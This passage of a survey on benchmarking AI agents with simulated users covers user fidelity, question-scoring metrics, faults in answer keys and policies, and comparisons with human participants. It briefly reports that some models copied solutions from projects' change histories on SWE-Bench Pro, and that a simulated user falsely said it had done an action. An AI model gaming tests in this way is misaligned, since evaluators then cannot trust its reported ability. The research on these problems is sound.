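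This is a strict standard. If the chances were independent, a simulated user with a 96% chance of meeting each of 5.7 criteria would pass only about 79% of episodes (0.96 to the power of 5.7). Failures probably cluster in the same conversations, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the user in the same 375 tasks:

| Simulated user | Agent's average reward | User's fidelity | Cost of the user per episode |
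|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | $0.025 |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | $0.018 |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | $0.014 |

The agent's reward varied by 15.2 points across the seven simulated users, although the agent never changed. Half of this spread comes from GPT-5.4 mini, and the other six users are within 7.6 points of each other. Jain and Sandhu ran each task only once per user, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Even so, a gap of several points between two agents in different papers could come entirely from the choice of simulated user.

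An agent can earn a high reward even when the simulated user breaks its instructions. Across all seven models, the user broke its instructions at least once in 24.4% of the episodes in which the agent succeeded. The agent earned a higher reward with Qwen3.6 35B as the user than with Gemma 31B, although Qwen broke its instructions far more often. In one telephone support task, Gemma 26B said it was switching off airplane mode but never did, and the agent still succeeded.

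Telephone support had the most violations. Fidelity there averaged 55% across the seven models, compared with 82% in retail. Barres and colleagues had found fewer user errors in telephone support than in retail. The results may differ because the two studies define errors differently. For example, Jain and Sandhu count a violation when a caller gives a name and phone number before the agent asks, which does little harm to the outcome.

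### Why early disclosure hardly changes the reward

Premature disclosure was the most common violation, with 480 failures, compared with 134 for abandoning or changing the goal. Abandoning or changing the goal reduced the agent's success rate by an average of 51.5 points, compared with only 4.3 for premature disclosure. In more than half of the comparisons involving premature disclosure, the agent did slightly better.

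This is probably because these tasks are scored mainly on the final outcome. If a customer gives a phone number unprompted, the agent can still look up the account and make the right change, but it skips a step that the task was supposed to test. Among successful episodes, the agent made 1.06 fewer tool calls and asked 0.26 fewer questions when the user disclosed too much. Jain and Sandhu found this pattern with all seven simulated users and attribute it to the disclosure. But the simulated users determined when to disclose, so some of the difference could arise if they say more in tasks that need fewer steps anyway.

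The small effect on reward probably doesn't carry over to benchmarks of vague requests. In the τ-bench tasks, a competent agent would usually have asked for the phone number anyway. But many agents would never ask about resellers in the customer list task, so a manager who mentions resellers unprompted turns a likely failure into a success. Premature disclosure would therefore raise the scores of the agents that ask least.

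Talkative users could also affect training, because an agent that practices with them earns full reward for conversations in which it gathered less information itself. Jain and Sandhu did not train any agents to test this. They suggest choosing the cheapest simulated user that reaches a required level of fidelity. For a minimum of 84%, this is Gemma 31B, which costs less than a third as much as Gemini 3.5 Flash.

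The overall fidelity score is a poor guide for builders who care mainly about disclosure. When Jain and Sandhu left out the disclosure criteria, Qwen3.6 35B rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B fell from fourth to last. The models that withheld information well were not always the ones that followed their other instructions, so builders need to check each kind of failure separately.

### Errors in the fidelity scores

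Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and graded the conversations, so it may have repeated its own misreadings of the instructions. One of the two researchers did the only human check, reading ten tasks in full and reviewing another 50 criteria and judgments. This check led to two changes in the method, but with a single rater it could not measure whether people would agree on the verdicts.

The grader misses some failures. In telephone support, a program can check for these without a language model by comparing the user's actions with the ones the task requires. In 54 episodes, the user had skipped a required action. In 23 of these, the user still passed every criterion, and in 20 it passed a criterion directly about that action. Counting the skipped actions would change the telephone support scores by 1 to 7 points without changing the order of the models.

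The results also come from a single agent, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort. A weaker agent might ask for less and benefit more from whatever the user volunteers.

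## Scoring the agent against the planted intent

Even when the simulated user follows its instructions, the builder has to choose what to score. Most benchmarks use an end-to-end test, which compares only the finished work with the answer key. As the first section explained, such a test can't show whether a failure came from misreading the request or from poor work, or whether a success came from a good question or a lucky guess. So researchers also score the agent's questions, or test whether the agent has identified the task before it starts work.

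### Scoring the questions as well as the work

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), score both the work and the questions. They took 150 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database questions from a benchmark called BIRD. Annotators then planted three to five "blockers" in each. A blocker is a gap that the agent can't close by exploring or reasoning. There are three types:

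- missing information (42%), such as a question about "quick pit stops" that doesn't define "quick"
- ambiguous requests (36%), such as one about "countries in the Middle East", which people count differently
- contradictions (22%), such as a question about northern California schools that names southern California ones

Each blocker has one correct resolution in a registry that the agent can't see. The agent can question a simulated user, played by Llama 3.3 70B. If a question targets a blocker, the user gives the resolution. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". The agent can discover many blockers only while working on the task. When Claude Opus 4.6 had no tools for inspecting the databases, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%.

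To prevent lucky passes, Elfeki and colleagues accept only blockers with too many possible answers to guess or search through. They also test each task to confirm that the reference models pass at most 5% of the time without a user to ask, and that at least one model passes close to 90% of the time when given every resolution. A pass is therefore good evidence that the agent asked. However, the benchmark leaves out everyday gaps that an agent could sensibly fill with the usual reading.

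The score for questions is called Ask-F1:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose an agent resolves four of five blockers but asks 50 questions, of which four are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 14.5%, compared with a simple average of 44%, because Ask-F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure. If the agent had asked five questions, four of them relevant, its Ask-F1 would be 80%.

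The table shows the results for four leading models of early 2026. A task counts as solved if at least one of three tries succeeds.

| Model and task type | Solved with all details given | Solved with a user to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
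| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

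The GPT models asked too little in both kinds of task. On the database questions, Gemini resolved nearly as many blockers as Opus but asked more irrelevant questions.

The success rates make the agents look worse at asking than they are, because one unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. Opus resolved 61% of the database blockers. If each blocker had an independent 61% chance of being resolved, Opus would resolve all four in a task about 14% of the time, and would do so at least once in three tries about 36% of the time. That is close to the 39% of tasks it solved.

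Models can also rank differently on Ask-F1 and on success. Opus had the lowest Ask-F1 on the programming tasks but solved the most of them, because irrelevant questions lower precision without harming the work. A sensible question also gets no credit if the annotators didn't record its subject, as with the "answerable" questions in the CLARITI study.

Elfeki and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each relevant question, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of blockers it found. Its Ask-F1 on new database questions rose from 18% to 46%, and it solved more of them. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. Each test set had only 30 tasks, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

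### Gain per question

In LHAW, Pu and colleagues measure how much each question helps by dividing the improvement in the score by the number of questions asked. On the MCP-Atlas variants, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more of the 100 variants when they could ask the user. Sonnet gained 0.17 points per question and GPT-5.2 gained 0.07, so Sonnet needed about six questions for each extra variant it solved, while GPT-5.2 needed about 15.

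A language model also reviewed the runs in which agents asked questions. It judged that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of them, the highest share of the five models. Gemini 3 Flash most often asked too little (31%), followed by Gemini 3 Pro (27%) and the two Claude models (25% each). These figures leave out runs with no questions, so they understate how often models that rarely ask are asking too little. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, never asked anything on the SWE-Bench Pro variants.

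Gain per question can overrate models that rarely ask questions. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure of all, 0.24 on the variants from TheAgentCompany, where it asked questions in only 18% of runs. But its success rate rose by 4.8 points, compared with 6.5 for GPT-5.2, which gained 0.04 per question. The measure also divides the percentage-point gain in success rate by the total number of questions, so the same agent would score about half as much on a set of tasks twice as large. Scores can therefore be compared meaningfully only within one set of tasks.

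The measure is an average, which hides how little the last few questions may add. Pu and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas with different descriptions of the user:

| How the prompt describes the user | Questions asked | Gain in checkpoint score, in points | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only if necessary | 124 | 16.7 | 0.13 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 | 0.13 |
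| Busy with other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 | 0.10 |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 | 0.09 |

The first two rows have the same gain per question, but the agent got more done in the second. Its 62 additional questions added 6.6 points, while the 80 between the second row and the last added only 2.3. A builder who knows roughly how much an interruption burdens users could use such a comparison to decide how much the agent should ask.

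### Scoring whether the agent identified the task

An agent can score well on its questions without understanding the answers. Dai and colleagues test understanding directly with the 15 candidate tasks mentioned in the first section. They describe the conversation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for decisions made without seeing the full state of the world. The state consists of the full specification, the user's current intent state and the conversation so far, but the agent sees only the conversation.

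The intent state represents which parts of the goal the user has revealed, refined or left unsaid. A run works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the specification as a vaguer wish. For a toy excavator, the most abstract version is "I need something to keep him busy". The most concrete describes a small child who loves construction vehicles.
2. The agent replies to the user, either with a question or with a signal that it is ready to start the task.
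3. In a separate thread, the agent ranks the 15 candidates, so that it can't pick up hints from them during the conversation.
4. If the agent hasn't stopped, the simulated user answers from its current intent state. Another model, the intent evolver, then moves that state closer to the full specification, depending on the conversation.

The specification itself never changes, unlike in designs where the user's goal can change during the work.

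Dai and colleagues used shopping tasks, professional assignments from GDPVal and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. For shopping, the 14 wrong candidates are the first Amazon results for a search that describes the product. For the other tasks, a language model creates them by changing details of the real specification, such as the price and closing date in an offer for a building. Dai and colleagues also checked that the real specification didn't stand out among these altered versions. Without seeing any conversation, a model ranked it first 3.2% of the time for GDPVal and 6.9% for Terminal-Bench, compared with 6.7% expected by chance.

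The main measures use the agent's ranking at the point where it stops asking:

commit accuracy = share of runs in which the intended task ranks first

normalized rank = 1 − (rank − 1) / 14

reward = 1.5 × normalized rank − 0.02 × turns

An agent that ranks the right task first after six turns scores 1.5 − 0.12 = 1.38. An agent that ranks it third after two turns has a normalized rank of 0.857 and scores about 1.25, nearly as much, although it would do the wrong task. Moving the right task up one place raises the score about as much as using five fewer turns.

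A model can earn a fairly high reward with low accuracy if it stops early and ranks the right task reasonably high. With the abstract shopping wishes, GPT-5.4 chose the right product 12.9% of the time and earned a reward of 0.71, while Qwen3.5 27B chose it 32.3% of the time and earned 0.68. By the formula, even an agent that ranked the candidates at random after one turn would average 0.73, a higher reward than eleven of the fourteen models earned in shopping. Builders who use this reward should also report accuracy.

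Partial credit can have a similar effect even when turns aren't penalized. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), Sikes and Sreedharan gave models planning problems in which a simulated person's goal had several parts, some of them hidden. On a set of satellite problems, Qwen3.5 27B identified 74% of the parts without asking any questions, but got the whole goal right in only 12% of problems. Likewise, a list for the sales manager with the right period and measure is still wrong if it includes resellers.

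### Models and people at the same task

With abstract wishes, the models' average accuracy was 22% in shopping, 28% on GDPVal and 32% on Terminal-Bench. Dai and colleagues also gave 50 people an easier test, in which they questioned the simulated user about five products and the user started with the concrete version of the wish. People were right 48% of the time. Under the same conditions, the median model was right about 25% of the time and the best, GLM-5.1, 36.9%.

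The standard error is about 7 points for people and 6 for GLM-5.1, so people's lead over the best model could be due to chance. Their lead also depends heavily on the product. People identified an antacid in 67% of sessions, while most models did so in fewer than 16%. With dog treats, people were right 67% of the time and most models at least 80%.

In the most informative test, the models received the conversations people had held with the simulated user. The median model's accuracy rose from 25% to 49.5%, and eight models did better than the people who had asked the questions. This suggests the models could interpret useful answers but were worse at getting them.

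General ability at the work explained only 43% of the differences between models in normalized rank on GDPVal and 50% on Terminal-Bench. Models that identified tasks well in one setting also tended to do so in the others, even after Dai and colleagues adjusted for ability.

### What entropy adds

Normalized entropy measures how widely a model spreads its confidence over the candidates. Dai and colleagues label the candidates A to O in shuffled order and read off the probability that the model assigns to each letter. Entropy is then:

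entropy = −(sum of p × log p over all candidates) / log 15

Normalized entropy is 1 if the model assigns equal probability to all 15 candidates and 0 if it assigns all the probability to one. If it splits the probability equally among three candidates, entropy is about 0.41. Information gain is the fall in entropy over the conversation.

Information gain measures growing confidence, which may be misplaced. Qwen3.5 9B had a gain of 0.29 in shopping but was confidently wrong in 53% of runs. After Dai and colleagues trained it with a version of the reward, its gain fell to 0.15, but it was confidently wrong in only 19% of runs. Its accuracy rose from 15.2% to 23.6%, while its reward rose from 0.24 to 0.62. Someone who saw only the reward would probably overestimate how much the model had improved at finding the right product.

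### How much the simulated user affects the scores

Dai and colleagues also compared the simulated user with people. People described products from their own purchase histories to three models, with about 25 people per model, and simulated users then described the same products. On average, the models identified the product in 40.9% of conversations with people and 42.0% of those with simulated users. Conversations averaged 13.2 turns with people and 12.5 with simulated users.

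The difference was larger than average for GPT-5.4, which was right 50.0% of the time with people and 36.5% with simulated users. It did better than Qwen3.5 397B with people but worse with simulated users, though the samples are small enough that this could be due to chance. The study therefore supports the claim that simulated users roughly match people on average, but gives little evidence that they rank models correctly.

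In another test, Dai and colleagues removed the intent evolver, so the user's intent was fixed from the start. All three models' rewards rose by roughly 0.2 to 0.3, and GPT-5.4 needed about two fewer turns. Dai and colleagues conclude that without the evolver, the user reveals too much too early. Moving up two places in the ranking corresponds to a reward increase of about 0.21, so changing the simulated user can affect reward as much as a substantial difference between agents.

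### Faults in the answer key

All these scores are valid only if the planted intent and the answer key agree. A builder who removes details from an existing task also inherits any faults in its tests. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, 35.5% of the 138 examined tasks had tests that required one particular way of writing the fix, as in the `get_annotation` case. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description never mentioned. In one task from the SymPy mathematics library, the tests check all three problems fixed by the original code change, but the description covers only one.

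An agent can't overcome such faults by asking questions, because a simulated user given only the original description also lacks the missing details. The agent then fails whether it receives the vague request or the full one.

The same audit found that a model may use details that the task description doesn't give. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. In a benchmark of vague requests, a pass like this would look like a good guess.

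OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro, from which both HiL-Bench and LHAW take tasks. An automated filter selected 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. Human reviewers judged 249 of these broken, and AI agents working under human supervision judged 200 broken. The faults included missing requirements, misleading descriptions, tests that were too strict, and tests that accepted incomplete fixes. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

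HiL-Bench and LHAW select tasks that leading models could usually solve with full information. This should exclude many tasks with overly strict tests, but not tasks whose tests accept incomplete fixes, because these are easier to pass. If the missing detail affects only a part of the work that the tests don't cover, an agent can guess wrongly and still pass.

Checks by a language model can also be unreliable. *Veritas* (2026), an audit of agent benchmarks, found that the judge in MCP-Atlas gave different verdicts on identical work in 72 of 500 tasks. In 47, it rejected a correct answer that was worded differently. In LHAW, an inconsistent judge could make a variant look divergent when the agent did the same thing each time.

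### Faults in the company policy

In the τ-bench family, the answer key depends on the company's policy as well as the user's intent. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, found that the policy allowed more than one defensible outcome in 7 of the 50 airline tasks in τ²-Bench. For example, the policy mentions offering compensation after the agent confirms the facts and changes or cancels the reservation. Agents tended to conclude that they couldn't compensate a customer whose reservation stayed the same, but the key expected them to. In the two affected tasks, only one of 24 runs passed.

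The success rate averaged 37% on the seven tasks and 51% on the rest. Excluding these tasks raised GPT-5's overall score from 60.0% to 64.5% and widened its lead over Kimi K2 Thinking from 12.5 to 16.2 points. Selection explains part of the difference, because Cao confirmed a loophole only in tasks where at least one run had failed. The audit also relied on one researcher's view of what was defensible. But all seven tasks, along with 22 others, were independently revised for the next version of the benchmark, τ³-bench.

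The revisions changed the users' instructions or the expected actions but left the policy unchanged. In two tasks, a customer has a ticket that can't be changed but can be upgraded, and the policy doesn't address whether the ticket can be changed after an upgrade. The revised key allows that change for one customer and forbids it for the other. Cao argues that adding one clear sentence to the policy would settle both cases and prevent the same problem in new tasks.

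Some of the tests in τ²-Bench are also too weak. Of the 146 tasks that *Veritas* covers, 33 have checks that accept work that is only almost right, although they reject an agent that does nothing. In another 24, an agent that does nothing passes the database comparison, perhaps because the correct response is to refuse the request.

### What to check before removing details

Before making a task vague, a builder should check the complete version. Five checks would catch most of the faults above:

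1. **Compare the answer key with the intent.** Every requirement in the key should follow from the intent or from something the agent can find. If the tests for the customer list require a particular file name, the simulated user needs to know it.
2. **Score some deliberately different results.** For the customer list, these could be a correct list, a correct list with its columns in another order, a list with one reseller left in, and an empty file. The first two should pass and the others should fail. Scoring only the reference answer isn't enough, because, as *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) points out, the reference and the check can share the same error.
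3. **Score the same work several times.** This matters most when a language model is the judge.
4. **Look for rules with more than one reasonable outcome.** The builder can then clarify the rule or accept each outcome.
5. **Check whether the agent can recall or look up the answer.** OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 a short hint about one task, and the model reproduced the exact fix. Agents may also find the answer in the project's files. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

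## Comparing simulated users with people

Researchers use simulated users for two purposes that need different evidence. One is to supply missing information, as in *Ambig-SWE*, and contract fidelity is enough for that. A simulated sales manager who writes "Certainly! Please exclude all resellers" works as well as one who types "no resellers", and using the same polite manager for every agent even helps.

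The other purpose of simulated users is to stand in for real ones. Suppose a company reads that an agent completes 75% of simulated customers' requests and expects similar results with its own customers. That expectation is reasonable only if people and simulated users have produced similar results on the same tasks.

Two studies have tested this on τ-bench. In both, people took the simulated customer's place while the agent and the tasks stayed the same.

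### How simulated customers behave

The larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people in the United States through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 retail and airline tasks. Each participant read a customer's instructions, chatted with an agent based on GPT-5.2 and filled in a survey. The researchers then ran 31 simulated users on the same tasks with the same agent.

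They compared behavior on four dimensions:

- communication style, such as the length of messages and the use of polite words
- information pattern, such as the number of order numbers and email addresses per message, and the share of the user's words that comes in the first two messages
- clarification, such as how often the user expresses doubt or asks what the agent means
- reaction to errors, such as how often the user shows frustration, makes accusations or tries another approach

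Each dimension contains several features. If M is the simulated user's average for a feature and H is the average for people, then:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o used polite words in 49.0% of its messages and people did so in 15.3%, which gives a similarity of about 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a similarity of about 7. A dimension's score is the average similarity across its features.

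Two more scores cover outcomes and ratings. The outcome score is high if the agent succeeds about as often with the simulated user as with people at each level of difficulty. The rating score is high if the model fills in the survey as people did. The composite index is the average of all six scores. The table shows a selection, and its first row shows how closely the three groups of people match each other.

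| User | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcomes | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
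| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 73.4 | 59.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. More capable models were not reliably more realistic. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, well above the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (66.0) scored higher than Claude Opus 4. Newer models tended to do better only in the GPT series.

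In one retail task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the person playing the customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later couldn't say which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences and said it didn't remember the order number. It finished in three turns, while the person took eight.

The index gives such differences in style as much weight as differences that affect the task. One style feature is the share of messages with a dash, which was 59% for GPT-5-mini and 1.7% for people on a subset of the tasks, but this difference probably doesn't affect the agent. The information pattern matters more for a test of ambiguous requests, and the best simulated user on that measure, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 88.9, fairly close to people. The features are also averages, so a simulated user that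 behaved the same way in every conversation could match a varied group of people.

The behavior is hard to correct with a prompt. The researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration after errors, then tested it on 50 tasks. It became less polite and put less information in its first messages, and both changes made it more like people. But the share of its messages that expressed doubt rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and it showed less emotion than before. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

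Simulated users also behave differently from people in tasks other than customer service. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) covers 24 simulated users in coding and writing tasks and reports a large gap between their behavior and that of real users, including some behaviors that real users don't show.

### An easier test for the agent

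The agent succeeded more often when most of the general-purpose models played the user than it did with people. Its success rate was 63.6% with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The researchers call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated users who volunteer information, keep cooperating when the agent makes mistakes and never get really annoyed.

That explanation is plausible, but they did not change these behaviors one at a time to see which mattered. Cooperation can also work against the agent. In one airline task, the agent pointed out that the reservation GPT-4o had named was for a different trip. GPT-4o apologized and asked the agent to add three bags to it anyway. The person with the same instructions rejected the proposed changes and repeated that it was the wrong reservation.

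### How simulated users rate the agent

The survey asked about task completion and the quality of the conversation. The researchers looked most closely at GPT-5.1, which rated the same conversations as the participants did. It rated quality much higher than people did, by 1.11 points on a three-point scale of how human the agent seemed and by 0.83 points on a five-point scale of willingness to use the agent again. It rated task completion slightly lower, by 0.15 points.

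Participants also disagreed with τ-bench's scoring. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it scored as successes. The researchers conclude that the automatic score misses most of what users care about.

The participants may still have been wrong about some tasks. They knew what the customer wanted, but a customer can be content with a refund that went to the wrong card. The answer key can also be wrong or exclude a reasonable alternative. *GAUGE* (2026) reports a similar split in simulated conversations, where approval from language models and from a panel of three people was unrelated to success on an objective test. A high satisfaction score is therefore poor evidence that the agent did the task correctly, even when it comes from people.

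### Calibration error

*Lost in Simulation* is the smaller study, with 18 retail tasks, but its participants were more varied. It covers people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each participant did four tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o.

The researchers first ran the τ-bench retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user. They sorted the tasks into six bins by the number of successes, from none to five, and picked three tasks from each. They then calculated how far people's results differed from the simulated ones:

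calibration error = sum over all bins of w × |h − s|

Here h is the agent's success rate with people in a bin, s is its success rate with simulated users, and w is the bin's share of the human conversations.

Suppose there are two bins, hard tasks and easy tasks, with half of the conversations in each. The agent solves 20% of the hard tasks and 80% of the easy ones with simulated users, and 40% and 60% with people. Both averages are 50%, so comparing them would show no difference. But the calibration error is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 20 = 20 points, because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out.

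With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time and the calibration error was 15.1 points. Success rates with people and with the simulated user differed most for two groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks, which the agent had never solved with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks it had solved 60% of the time with the simulated user, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

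Part of the first difference would appear even if simulated users behaved exactly like people, because the same five simulated runs were used both to sort the tasks into bins and to calculate the simulated success rates. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of failing all five runs. The task then falls in the lowest bin, where the simulated success rate is zero and the rate with people can only be equal or higher. A fresh set of simulated runs would probably have scored above zero there too. This effect explains little of the shortfall in the 60% bin, but that bin contains only three tasks.

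The Sim2Real study reduces this problem by grading difficulty using the average across all its simulated users. Its three groups of people also differed from each other by 8.1 points on a similar measure. A calibration error of 15.1 looks smaller against that ordinary variation than it does against zero.

### Differences between groups of people

The US participants in *Lost in Simulation* were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

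| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Standard American English, 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| AAVE, 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

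Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for AAVE speakers. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The gap grew from 8 percentage points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, although the oldest AAVE group had only 22 people. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

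The simulated success rate on these tasks was 50.0%, close to the rate for speakers of Standard American English but more than 10 points above the rate for AAVE speakers. The study shows that a single simulated customer can't represent both US groups, but it can't separate dialect from other differences between them.

Giving the simulated user a local name and home city did not reliably reduce calibration error. An Indian name and a home in Mumbai lowered the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi raised it for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

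The agent's score also depended on which model simulated the user. On all 115 retail tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the user and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a spread of about 9 points. GPT-4o and Kimi K2 Thinking fell in between. Jain and Sandhu found a wider spread with seven newer simulated users, as described earlier.

### The direction of the error

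Both studies suggest that simulated users make an agent look better on average. The difference was about 5 points for US participants in *Lost in Simulation* (50.0% against 45.2%) and up to 14 points in the Sim2Real study, depending on the model. Their results differ on the hardest tasks, where *Lost in Simulation* reports that simulated users make the agent look worse. The sorting probably explains some of that result.

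The studies also differ in ways that could affect the size of the error. The Sim2Real study used a much stronger agent and did not select tasks for difficulty. Its researchers also kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that participants had followed their instructions well enough. This filter was sensible, but it probably removed some confused or careless users, who would have lowered the agent's success rate. The gap between simulated users and an unfiltered crowd could therefore be larger than the study measured.

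Dai and colleagues, whose participants described their own past purchases, found almost no average difference. The error therefore seems to depend on the task, the agent, the people and the simulated user, so subtracting a fixed number of points from every score can't correct for it.

The causes of failure also differed. *Lost in Simulation* examines 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. It attributes 62% of the failures with people to the user alone, compared with 40% of those with simulated users. A developer who reads only simulated conversations would see mostly the agent's mistakes, and might never work on helping users who misread a question or give the wrong order number.

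### The people were also playing a part

Participants in both τ-bench studies played customers with goals assigned on cards, such as exchanging a lamp or booking a flight, so neither study observed people pursuing their own goals. The instructions stayed in front of them throughout. In *Lost in Simulation*, participants also had to open by giving an email address from the card, and they were not supposed to invent anything beyond what the card said.

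Having participants work from a card could bias the comparison in either direction. A real sales manager might forget to mention resellers, while a participant can read the exclusion on the card. But a participant may overlook a line about the payment method that a customer spending their own money would remember. Some failures that the researchers blamed on users may come from misreading a card. Participants also lose nothing if the agent cancels the wrong order, so they may get less angry than a real customer would.

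The cards also describe complete goals, and the tests weren't designed around vague requests. The results show that simulated customers give names and order numbers more readily than people do, but not how either group would answer a question about a preference they hadn't considered, because the cards left them nothing to decide.

### Learning from a simulated user

An imperfect simulated user can still be good enough to train an agent. The clearest evidence comes from Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They trained an assistant to ask questions before it writes a prompt for an image generator:

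1. They took a detailed description of a photograph, hid between one and 15 details, and had a language model turn the rest into a short request.
2. The assistant questioned a simulated user that knew the full description and had instructions to answer only what the assistant asked.
3. The assistant wrote a final description. Its reward was the share of the hidden details that this description contained.

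The assistant, a version of Qwen3 8B, could ask a patient simulated user one question per hidden detail. It recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it could not ask anything, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested both versions on 76 people, who completed 456 rounds. Participants looked at a photograph, wrote their own request for a matching image, and answered questions until they chose to stop.

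| Average per round | Untrained assistant | Trained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Words exchanged | 194.5 | 266.8 |
| Time in seconds | 533.7 | 439.9 |
| Gain in similarity of the description | 0.0177 | 0.0350 |
| Gain in similarity of the image | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The last two rows show how much closer the result came to the original after the questions. Similarity was measured between vectors, as in ColBench's design tasks. The trained assistant roughly doubled the gain with fewer questions, although its questions and people's answers were longer. The gains are small in absolute terms, and similarity to a photograph doesn't show whether users would be more satisfied.

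The simulated users did not accurately model how long people keep answering questions. Real participants stopped sooner with the better assistant, perhaps because they felt they had said enough. The researchers had also trained a version with simulated users who stopped answering at a random point, but this gave no clear advantage. The questions learned from simulated users still worked with real participants. However, these participants also had an assigned intent, since they could look at the photograph throughout.

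Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, found a less encouraging result for ordinary conversation. They trained copies of the same small assistant with different simulated users and compared them in a study with 283 people. The copy trained with a language model told to play a user did no better than the untrained assistant, winning 50.6% of comparisons. The copy trained with a model that had learned from real users' messages won 58.1%.

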